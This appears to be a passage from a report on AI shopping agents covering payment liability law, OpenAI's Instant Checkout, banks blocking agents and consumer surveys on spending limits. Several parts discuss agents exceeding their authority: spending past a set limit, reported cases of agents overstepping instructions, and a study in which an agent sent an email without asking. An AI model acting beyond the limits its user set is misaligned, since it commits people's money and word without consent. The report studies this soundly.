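If an approval takes one minute and the customer values their time at $20 an hour and notices half of all mistakes, the threshold is $0.33 ÷ (0.03 × 0.5), or about $22. Approving a $25 purchase is barely worth the time, while approving a $300 one clearly is. The threshold should be higher for things that are easy to return and lower for non-refundable tickets.

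### Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions

Payment law in the United States and the European Union protects customers well against thieves but less well against an agent they chose to use.

In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. For debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets limits that rise if the customer is slow to report the problem.

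Under the official commentary on the regulations for both kinds of card, a customer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then exceeds their authority is liable until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. An AI agent that exceeds its authority is in a similar position, but it is not a legal person, so courts could treat it differently. They might treat the agent as the customer's own tool, or the company that runs it as the authorised person, and in either case the customer would probably still bear the loss.

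In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive counts a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to €50 if someone misused their card, or the full amount if the customer was grossly negligent. The bank cannot prove consent with only its record that the card was used.

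The directive also gives customers eight weeks to request a refund of a payment they authorised through the seller, if they did not agree to an exact amount and the seller took more than they could reasonably have expected. This could help with open-ended permissions. EU consumer law also lets people return most online purchases within 14 days, while the United States has no general equivalent.

| What went wrong | United States | European Union |
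|---|---|---|
| The agent spends $140 despite a $100 limit | Probably the customer's loss, if they gave the agent their card | Probably the bank's loss if the customer's consent, in the agreed form, stopped at $100; otherwise uncertain |
| The agent buys the wrong size for $95 | The customer's loss, unless the shop accepts a return | The customer can usually return the shoes |
| A thief steals the card details from the agent | Mostly the bank's or shop's loss | Mostly the bank's or shop's loss, unless the customer was grossly negligent |

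Signed records would help most in the first case. If the customer can prove that they signed a $100 limit, they have a much better argument that the bank or payment provider should have refused the $140 payment. Signed records don't help with the wrong size, since the payment was within the limit and the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

The protocols do not settle who should pay when a purchase goes wrong. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves it to others to resolve the dispute. OpenAI's payment specification leaves refunds and chargebacks to the shop and its payment provider. A shop could therefore lose money because of a mistake by an agent it did not choose.

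The company that runs the agent is usually in the best position to prevent such mistakes. A customer might be able to sue, but few people would sue over a pair of shoes, and the terms of service may limit what the company owes. A promise from the company to refund any purchase outside the signed limits would be more useful to most customers than a better audit trail.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

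OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT on September 29, 2025. It let users in the United States buy single items from Etsy sellers by tapping "Buy" and confirming the delivery and payment details. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) promised that more than a million merchants on Shopify, a platform for online shops, would follow soon. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) suggested that chatbot shopping could upend e-commerce.

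Shops paid OpenAI a fee on each sale. OpenAI said that it did not favour items with Instant Checkout and that the fee did not influence product results. But when several shops sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. It said it did this for the user experience, though it also earned money when people bought from those shops.

Digital Commerce 360's *OpenAI expands agentic commerce push* (February 2026) still described a growing business. In March, The Information reported that OpenAI would scale back its checkout feature. On March 24, OpenAI confirmed that it would let merchants use their own checkouts and focus on helping people find products, saying the first version had not been flexible enough.

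The simplest explanation is that people did not buy much. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), Etsy made millions of items available but did not see many sales. Walmart executive Daniel Danker said that conversion rates (the share of potential buyers who complete a purchase) were three times lower for products sold inside the chatbot than for those that required clicking through to Walmart's site.

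Walmart's comparison is the best evidence available, but the two groups of products were not the same, and people who click through to a shop may already be more serious about buying.

A shortage of merchants also limited the feature's sales. Shopify's president said in March that only about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI’s big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*. The shortage helps explain low total sales, but not the results at Etsy and Walmart, which had many products to sell.

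Missing systems probably mattered more. An executive at a large retailer said the feature needed live stock levels, coupons, loyalty schemes and store pick-up, and Modern Retail reports that it never had them. Leigh McKenzie of the marketing software company Semrush also blamed the difficulty of keeping product data accurate across tens of millions of items. The evidence that sales tax was an obstacle is weaker. Under the protocol, the shop remained the seller and processed the payment, although it had to give ChatGPT a correct total for the customer to approve.

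Customers may have preferred familiar shops. McKenzie pointed out that people trust checkouts they already know, such as Apple Pay and Amazon's one-click ordering. Danker said that Walmart's customers worried about getting five separate boxes when they wanted everything in one. Retailers have an interest in this explanation because they want to keep control of their customers and show them other products. But the complaint about boxes is convincing, since Instant Checkout launched without a way to buy several items together.

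Instant Checkout seems to have failed mainly because it offered too little. Someone with a Walmart account and a saved card avoided a few clicks but gave up their basket and their discounts. Voice orders had a similar problem. The failure is weak evidence about whether people would let an agent buy things on its own, because the customer still chose the product and confirmed each step.

### Banks and shops that keep agents out

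A customer's permission is of little use if the bank or shop refuses to deal with the agent. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, calling such access too risky for clients and the bank (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). JPMorgan still lets customers share their data through approved services. Within a week, other large US banks had taken a similar position, letting agents see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

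JPMorgan extended its restrictions to card payments in November. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that the bank was blocking purchases when customers had given an agent their card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup.

There is limited evidence that customers' own agents cause harm. Axios reported that some had appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The case against giving agents card numbers is stronger. According to a Cloud Security Alliance research note described by Hong, criminals allegedly used three AI agents to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from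 two of them. An agent that stores card numbers gives such criminals another target.

JPMorgan seems to object more to the method than to agents themselves. In December, it was in talks with technology companies about letting their agents pay with Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). An official connection would let the bank set the conditions. It would also keep Chase cards in use if shopping moves to agents, so security is probably not the bank's only motive.

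Stripe completes agents' purchases with single-use virtual cards, so a stolen number soon becomes useless. But merchants told the Journal that these count as commercial cards, which cost them more to accept. Merchants may therefore bear the cost of reducing fraud, and some might respond by refusing purchases from agents or raising prices.

Shops have their own rules about agents:

- Amazon has blocked Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026.
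- Walmart runs its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, with payment through Walmart.
- Instacart and Lowe's let ChatGPT users look for products but send them to their own websites to pay.
- Expedia welcomes travellers who plan a trip with a chatbot, but wants them to book with Expedia directly.

An agent may be able to search everywhere but buy only in some places, which could distort its choices. If the cheapest shoes are at a shop that blocks the agent, the customer may never hear about them. Meta is working with Sierra, an AI customer service company, on a standard called Poppy that lets an agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission. The standard would help shops that want to admit some agents and block others, but it would not persuade a shop that sees agents as competitors to admit them.

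### Whether trust grows with each purchase

Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that the two companies are competing to set the standards for agent payments, while many shoppers still want to confirm purchases themselves. The companies' investment makes most sense if they expect trust to grow gradually, with customers first approving small orders, seeing that nothing went wrong, and later letting the agent buy without asking.

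There is little public data from late 2026 to judge this bet by. Yang reports in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Muse and another assistant, Instinct, were starting to gain traction in shopping, which suggests growth but doesn't show how much. In March, Instacart had said that only a very small percentage of its orders came directly through AI agents. To show growing trust, a payment company would have to publish how many customers come back, how many raise their limits and how many stop approving each order, because a count of all agent purchases would not be enough.

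Experience is also a slow way to learn how reliable an agent is. An agent that gets 3% of purchases wrong still has about a 69% chance of completing 12 in a row without a mistake. A customer would need roughly 100 flawless purchases to be fairly confident that the error rate was below 3%. At 12 a month, that would take more than eight months. If those purchases were all paper towels, the customer would still know little about how well the agent books flights.

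People seem to judge agents task by task. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reports a study of 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech who used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, none of which involved buying anything. The students used it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission.

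The students most wanted the agent to ask before acting in the email task, where this preference averaged 4.65 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. They also trusted the agent least in this task, at 3.10. All 20 objected that it had sent the email without asking, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" and conclude that it came from the agent exceeding its authority rather than from errors.

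The evidence for that conclusion is only suggestive. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so the quality of the results may have contributed to the discomfort. The researchers inferred regret from written comments instead of measuring it directly. The task was to draft and send an email, so the agent did not clearly disobey instructions by sending one. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a review.

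That reaction is a problem for standing permissions to pay. Like an email, an order makes a commitment to someone else on the customer's behalf, and a customer who has agreed to a purchase in advance may still expect to see the basket first. But the customer can often cancel or return a purchase, unlike an email. An agent that announces each order and leaves an hour to cancel might therefore avoid much of the regret without making the customer approve every purchase.

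## The spending limits people say they would set, and who would delegate

A customer who insists on approving every purchase has in effect set the agent's spending limit at zero. Since 2025, companies and consumer groups have surveyed tens of thousands of people about whether they would let an agent buy for them and what limits they would set. The share who say they would let an agent buy for them ranges from 4% to about 70%, largely because the questions differ. Answers about amounts are more consistent, and few respondents would let an agent spend more than $100 without asking.

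### How much an agent could spend

In a survey of 1,000 Americans that YouGov ran with Visa, 42% (about 420 people) said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI buy things for them. Of these likely users, 81% would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorisation, and 48% would not allow more than $25. The other 58% of respondents would presumably set lower limits.

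eMarketer's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* gives different numbers for what appears to be the same survey. It reports that 28% would need to approve any amount, and that 53% would require approval for purchases under $100. The two accounts fit together if each person chose one limit. In that case 28% would allow nothing, 20% up to $25, 33% between $25 and $100, and 19% more than $100. The 53% would then be the two middle groups, who *would* let an agent make some purchases under $100 without approval. eMarketer also seems to have reversed a figure on blame. It says that 36% hold the consumer responsible for an unwanted purchase, but YouGov says that 36% consider the user the least responsible.

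*77% use AI to shop. Few trust it to spend* (Martin, 2026) reports a survey by Exploding Topics, a company that tracks trends. All 1,009 US respondents, including those who never shop with AI, said how much they would trust an AI agent to spend if they told it to buy an item as soon as it became available. The most common answer was nothing, chosen by 31%. Another 17% chose a limit of $20, 21% chose $50, and 12% would go above $100.

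More than two-thirds of respondents would let the agent spend something, and the median limit was $50. Zero was the most common answer partly because people who would allow some spending were split among several amounts. If Exploding Topics had offered "up to $50" as a single option, it would have been the most common answer, at 38%.

In February 2026, the research firm Ipsos asked Americans how much they would let AI spend on a purchase. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) gives the answers of 557 people who would let AI buy things depending on the product or cost: 22% chose under $10, 26% chose $10–49, 23% chose $50–99, 16% chose $100–249 and 8% chose $250 or more. These figures seem to be each person's maximum, since it would be odd for more people to accept a $40 purchase than a $5 one. If so, nearly everyone in this group would allow small purchases and 24% would allow purchases of $100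 or more. Wilson instead takes the figures to mean that 48% would allow purchases under $50 and 16% would allow purchases over $100.

| Survey | Who answered | Would allow nothing | Would allow more than about $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | About 420 likely users | 28% | 19% |
| Exploding Topics | 1,009 adults | 31% | 12% |
| Ipsos | 557 people who would allow some purchases | Not applicable | 24% |

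The YouGov and Exploding Topics results are closer than they look, because YouGov's figure covers only likely users. If nobody else in YouGov's sample would allow an unapproved purchase, about 8% of the whole sample would allow more than $100, compared with 12% for Exploding Topics.

These limits seem to apply to single purchases, so they don't show how much people would let an agent spend in total.

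Two results from a Visa survey of US consumers are hard to reconcile. The trade publication Chain Store Age reports that six in ten would not let AI spend any amount without approval, yet 27% were comfortable with AI spending without limits. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the people who would allow any spending would allow unlimited spending. More likely, some people agreed with both statements without thinking much about either.

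### Willingness from 70% to 4%

Several companies report that most Americans are ready for purchasing agents. The highest figure is in the headline of PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*. The marketing agency Croud (2026) reports that 69% are open to AI buying without approval. A survey for the logistics company Radial found that 58% were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, according to Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest*. The payments company Adyen reported 51%, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Majority of US Consumers Ready to Let AI Handle Purchases* (2026).

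Other surveys suggest that few people are ready to let AI buy things for them. The research firm Gartner (2026) found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any of the lower-stakes categories it tested. In a survey for the consulting firm Accenture, 9% were open to fully autonomous purchasing (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, *Talk to my AI agent*, 2026). Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* reports that 8% of US shoppers told the email marketing company Omnisend they were "fully comfortable" with AI completing purchases. The lowest figure, 4%, comes from Clutch's *65% of Consumers Use AI to Research Products Before Making a Purchase* (2026).

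Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) has the best sample. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, drew 4,073 adults from a panel that it recruits by randomly selecting US households. It interviewed some by phone, which reached people who rarely go online, and some in Spanish. Of those surveyed, 64% were uncomfortable with an agent buying routine products without their approval for each purchase, and about 24% were comfortable.

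In the table below, quotation marks show the survey's own words. The dates for Adyen and Exploding Topics are publication dates.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croud | About May 2026 | 2,000 US adults | Open to AI buying without approval in at least one of ten categories | 69% |
| Radial | December 2025 and January 2026 | Two surveys of 1,000 US adults | Open to placing orders through an AI assistant | 58% |
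| Adyen | January 2026 | US consumers | Willing to let AI handle all of their shopping, including the purchase, once they have set preferences | 51% |
| YouGov and Visa | Undated | 1,000 Americans | Likely to let AI make purchases on their behalf | 42% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | 7,954 people in 15 markets who knew of AI tools | Have used or would consider using AI for this: "Have AI automatically purchase items" | 33% |
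| Consumer Reports | September–October 2025 | 4,073 US adults | Comfortable with an agent "purchasing routine products or services" without "needing your approval each time" | About 24% |
| Gartner | January 2026 | 322 US consumers | Willing to let AI make the purchase decision in a named low-stakes category | At most 11% |
| Accenture | 2026 | 25,590 people in 16 countries | Would let an agent start and complete purchases within set boundaries | 9% |
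| Omnisend | January 2026 | 1,072 US shoppers | "Fully comfortable" with AI completing purchases | 8% |
| Exploding Topics | April 2026 | 1,009 US consumers | Most they would trust an agent to spend on something they had asked it to buy | Median $50 |

### What the questions asked

Croud's 69% counts everyone who would accept purchases they had not approved in at least one of ten categories, from groceries to insurance. No category got more than 27%, and the average was 24%. The total would have been 27% if the same people had said yes every time, and about 94% if the answers for each category had been unrelated. People therefore differ a good deal in what they would delegate, but the total would have been higher if Croud had asked about twenty categories.

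The "at least one category" measure also makes the effect of an approval step look smaller. On that measure, 75% would use AI checkout with approval, six points more than without it. The average share within a category rose twelve points with approval, from 24% to 36%.

In the same survey, groceries were the most popular purchase to delegate if people could approve each one (41%). ConsumerAffairs' claim that people are most comfortable delegating low-risk, repetitive purchases such as groceries is true only in that case. Without approval, groceries got 22%, less than travel (26%) or electronics (25%). Subscriptions were the most popular purchase to delegate without approval, and Accenture similarly found the most support for autonomous purchasing in recurring services such as insurance and utilities. People may like delegating these because they are tedious to deal with, even when the sums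 are large.

Asking about a named category therefore explains most of the gap between Croud's 69% and Gartner's 11%. Gartner's sample was small, but chance would probably move its result by only three or four points. Much of the remaining gap may come from how much the AI would do. Gartner asked about letting AI make the decision, and many people who refused that would accept a smaller role for it. For household supplies, 31% would let AI narrow their choices.

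Accenture's results show how much this matters, because they all come from the same survey:

- 74% would tell an agent to carry out a specific task, such as reordering a product or returning shoes.
- 32% would let it choose a product within a budget, then check the choice before paying.
- 9% would let it choose and pay.

In the same survey, 74% trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. Hale (2026), in *Are we finally starting to trust agents?*, put this figure in the headline. People who trust an agent that much would probably refuse to let it buy anything alone only if they wouldn't let their best friend do so either.

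The fraud-prevention company SEON found that 50% of 2,026 US adults were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested, according to *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026).

Adding a condition to the question can change how many people say they would delegate a purchase. Ipsos found that 33% had used or would consider AI that buys items automatically, compared with 54% for AI that monitors prices and buys when they drop. Both buy automatically, but people probably found it easier to imagine what the price monitor would do and why they might want it.

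The answers a survey offers also affect its results. TechRadar's *Would you let AI make purchases for you?* reports an Omnisend survey in which 66% of US shoppers said they would not let AI buy for them, even to get a better deal. In Omnisend's January 2026 survey, only 20% were "not comfortable at all", while nearly three-quarters wanted some restriction. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but someone who wants restrictions has to say no to a question that doesn't mention any.

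Some surveys leave out the people most likely to refuse to delegate purchases. PwC surveyed 1,000 New Zealanders who had already used AI for shopping and found that 31% were comfortable with agents completing purchases. Ipsos left out people who had not heard of AI tools. These samples suit a company studying its likely customers, but the results don't describe the whole population.

### Sponsors with something to sell

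Most of these sponsors have an interest in the results. Croud advises brands on how to appear in AI recommendations, and Adyen and Visa handle payments, so all three gain if shops believe customers are ready for agents. SEON gains if companies think their customers are worried about fraud, so its incentive doesn't favour high numbers.

In Visa's September 2026 survey of 2,065 US consumers, conducted by Harris Poll, 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, while 61% said they would trust Visa to manage an agent's transactions, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*.

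The 38-point gap compares trust in a type of technology with trust in a company that many people already use, so it doesn't measure how much Visa's involvement would increase trust in an agent. Someone could trust Visa to process a payment correctly and still expect the agent to buy the wrong shoes. A fair test would describe the same agent to two randomly assigned groups and mention Visa to only one.

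Visa did less well in its earlier survey, *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* (2025), which asked people in the United States, Australia and New Zealand which companies they would trust to provide a shopping agent. PayPal, Amazon and Visa did best, at about 42%. Respondents all shopped online at least monthly, held a payment card and had watched a video of AI-assisted shopping, so they were probably more favourable than average.

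Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that trust was low whichever company provided the agent. Three-quarters of the online adults it surveyed in the United States, Britain and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent completing and paying for a purchase, even if they could set spending limits and rules first. Visa's name may well reassure some people, but neither of Visa's surveys shows that the name would persuade them to let an agent pay.

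### The conditions people ask for

Surveys agree better about safeguards than about willingness. Three of them offered US adults similar lists:

| Condition | Consumer Reports | Radial | SEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to reach a person | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| Approving each action or purchase | 45% | 53% | Not reported |
| Undoing or cancelling a mistake | 43% | 39% | 42% |
| Full reimbursement for the agent's mistakes | 44% | Not reported | Not reported |
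| Stronger identity checks | Not reported | 41% | 39% |
| Nothing would help, or no AI acting for them at all | 25% | 21% | 23% |

The figures in the last row are especially consistent. Roughly a quarter of Americans reject agents whatever the safeguards, and many others would consider using one on the right terms. But a person who asks to approve each purchase is not giving the agent discretion, and Radial's 58% who are open to AI orders must include many who would want to approve every order.

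People also worry about card security. Exploding Topics found that 51% were uncomfortable with AI tools storing their card details, and more than a third of people under 30 were very uncomfortable. In Radial's surveys, 46% would feel comfortable only with strong privacy protections, and 19% would not trust AI with payment information.

People also want to know whose interests the agent serves. In a survey covered by Chain Store Age, three-quarters of respondents said they would trust AI agents less if payments from brands influenced the recommendations. Ipsos found that 57% of Americans who would let AI buy for them would want to see its reasoning every time. In that group, 45% would restrict it to brands they had bought before or usually bought, and only 24% would let it pick whatever it rated best. A record of what the customer approved would meet few of these wishes, because it doesn't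 explain why the agent chose a product.

Likely users say they want more safeguards than the general public does. In the YouGov survey, 67% of them would use human review for transactions above a certain amount, and around 60% would want a "panic button" that stops all AI activity. Visa's *The rise of agentic AI* reports 34% and 29% for the same two features among all Canadians surveyed. The difference is probably because people who never intend to use an agent have little reason to care about its safeguards, not because likely users are more cautious.

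Most people also expect someone else to pay for an agent's mistakes. Consumer Reports asked who should be most responsible if an agent made a harmful financial decision without specific approval. Only 6% said the consumer, while 33% said the financial company that provided the agent. In SEON's survey, 65% of those with an opinion blamed the company behind the agent for a fraudulent transaction, and 14% blamed themselves. Likely users in the YouGov survey were more willing to accept responsibility for an unwanted purchase, with 28% ranking the user first. However, US payment law would probably leave many of these losses with the customer.

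### Testing whether a condition matters

People who pick safeguards from a list show which ones they would like, but not which ones would change their minds about delegating. They give up nothing by ticking another box, and few people would turn down a refund or a human to talk to.

Retail Dive reports that in a survey by the advertising company RTB House, 42% of US millennials said they would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return them within seven days, compared with about a third if they could not. The option to return purchases therefore seems to persuade roughly one in ten. The effect may differ in practice, because respondents did not have to return anything.

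The same result shows how much a suggested amount can influence people. About a third of millennials accepted a $250 budget with no right of return, but only 12% of Exploding Topics' respondents chose a limit above $100. The gap may partly be explained by millennials being more willing to delegate than older people, and by a budget covering several purchases. But it is also easier to agree to a proposed figure than to volunteer one.

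A choice experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would show people pairs of agents that differ in spending limit, return policy, approval step and price, and ask which they would use. Researchers could then estimate, for example, how much extra spending authority people would give an agent in exchange for free returns. Letting people use their chosen agent with real money would be better still.

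### Open to an order, but not placing one

Only 6% of people in Radial's surveys had placed an order through an AI assistant, about a tenth of the share who were open to it. Some of this gap comes from timing, since the surveys took place in December 2025 and January 2026, when few services offered such orders and OpenAI's Instant Checkout was only a few months old. Some of it comes from the question, because people can be open to ordering this way without wanting to.

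Even the 6% may be too high. Exploding Topics found that only 2% of people who shop with AI usually complete the whole process with it, from start to checkout. Ipsos found that 9% of Americans who knew of AI tools had used AI to buy items automatically, but respondents could have been thinking of an ordinary subscription.

Consumer Reports found direct evidence of this confusion when it asked whether people had ever used a financial service in which AI made decisions or acted for them without following fixed rules. Only 1% said yes, and most of them described things like overdraft protection or automatic transfers. Another 29% were unsure. SEON's finding that 68% of Americans use an "AI agent" every week probably reflects the same confusion, since many of them may have been thinking of chatbots. The chat histories, in which fewer than 1% of users asked for a financial task, are a better guide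 to what people were doing in 2025.

People are using AI more to help them shop. Croud found that the share of Americans who do so rose from 34% in October 2025 to 39% in May 2026. Adyen reported a rise from 12% to 35% in a year, and Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that use roughly doubled between mid-2024 and early 2026.

None of these series measures whether people are giving AI more authority to pay. Someone can compare prices with a chatbot every day without letting it spend any money. Omnisend has asked about AI purchases more than once, but it changed the question, so the results don't form a trend. YouGov or Exploding Topics could establish a trend by asking a similar sample the same question about spending limits every year.

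### Age and gender

Younger people are more willing to delegate purchases, but the size of the gap depends on how much authority they would give up.

| Generation | Likely to let AI buy for them (YouGov) | Would let AI choose and buy without approval (Ipsos) | Uncomfortable with an agent using their card (SEON) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z (born 1997–2012) | 47% | 27% | 47% |
| Millennials (born 1981–1996) | 48% | Not reported | 34% |
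| Generation X (born 1965–1980) | 45% | 4% | 52% |
| Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) | 33% | 4% | 65% |

Generation X is almost as willing as the younger groups to let AI buy things, but hardly anyone in it would let AI buy without their approval. Ipsos reports a combined figure of 4% for Generation X and baby boomers, so the share in each group may differ.

The youngest adults are not the most willing to delegate in every survey. In SEON's survey, millennials were clearly more comfortable than Generation Z with an agent using their card. Millennials are more likely to run a household and have a long list of things to buy, so they have more to gain from delegating. Ipsos found that 48% of Generation Z respondents across its 15 markets would not use AI to buy items automatically.

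Men and women differ more in how much they would let an agent spend than in whether they would use one. In the YouGov survey, 12% of each were very likely to let AI buy for them. Among likely users, 25% of men and 12% of women would allow purchases over $100, while women were nearly twice as likely to choose a limit under $25. This group included about 200 men and 200 women, so the 13-point gap in limits over $100 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could be from about 6 to 20 points. SEON also found that 56% of women and 43% of men were uncomfortable with an agent using their card.

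The evidence on income is mixed. Exploding Topics found that the highest earners were the most likely to allow large purchases, although 69% of them would not allow more than $100. Croud found that people who would delegate three or more categories were not much wealthier than average but more optimistic about their finances. Wealthier people can more easily absorb a $100 mistake, so income may affect the limit more than the decision to delegate.

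### Differences between countries

Ipsos asked people in 15 markets the same questions. The table shows the share who had used AI for each task or would consider it.

| Market | AI buys items automatically | AI monitors prices and buys when they drop |
|---|---|---|
| China | 66% | 76% |
| India | 60% | 75% |
| France | 17% | 38% |
| Canada | 16% | 48% |
| Japan | 16% | 26% |

People in China were four times as likely as Canadians to accept automatic buying, but only about 1.6 times as likely to accept it when a price drop triggered the purchase. Canadians therefore seem to object mainly to open-ended authority. The pattern was similar in France, but Japanese respondents were wary of both kinds of automatic buying.

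Reported use was also much higher in India (24%) and China (21%) than in the United States (9%), and it was only 2% to 4% in the most cautious countries. Wilson attributes the differences largely to trust. In India, 73% trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, compared with 25% in Canada. But trust can't be the whole explanation, because Americans were nearly twice as open to automatic buying as Germans, even though trust is almost as high in Germany (36%) as in the United States (39%).

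Some of the contrast may come from differences in who answers surveys and how they answer. A sample of people who know about AI tools may be younger and more urban in India than in France, and people in some countries are more likely to agree with whatever a survey proposes. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the exact size of the differences between them.

Croud also found people in Britain less willing than those in the United States, with 56% open to letting AI make purchases without their approval in at least one category. McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy* reports that 47% of respondents across Europe were uncomfortable letting AI manage even recurring purchases automatically.

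### Experience with AI

Experience with AI may predict willingness to delegate better than age does. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, December 2026) reports from survey data that AI experience and pressure predict who will be ready first to let an agent shop, pay and book for them. If pressure includes a lack of time, this would help explain why millennials are so open to agents.

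Exploding Topics found that 21% of the people who shop with AI most often would let an agent spend more than $100, compared with 12% of the whole sample. About half of these frequent users were very comfortable with AI tools storing their card details, compared with 19% of monthly users, 8% of occasional users and 1% of people who did not shop with AI.

The surveys can't establish that people will raise their limits as they gain experience, because people who already trusted AI were probably quicker to start shopping with it, and those who had bad experiences may have stopped. Still, 31% of Accenture's respondents said that trying low-cost, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents.

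Even among people who shop with AI every week, just over half would set a spending limit of $50 or less.

The prospect of AI making payments can put off people who do not already shop with AI. After learning about tools such as Instant Checkout, 45% of people who did not use AI for shopping said the tools made them *much less* likely to try it, while 73% of the most frequent AI shoppers said the tools made them more likely to shop with AI. A shopping assistant that cannot make payments might appeal to these non-users more than one with a spending limit they have to set.
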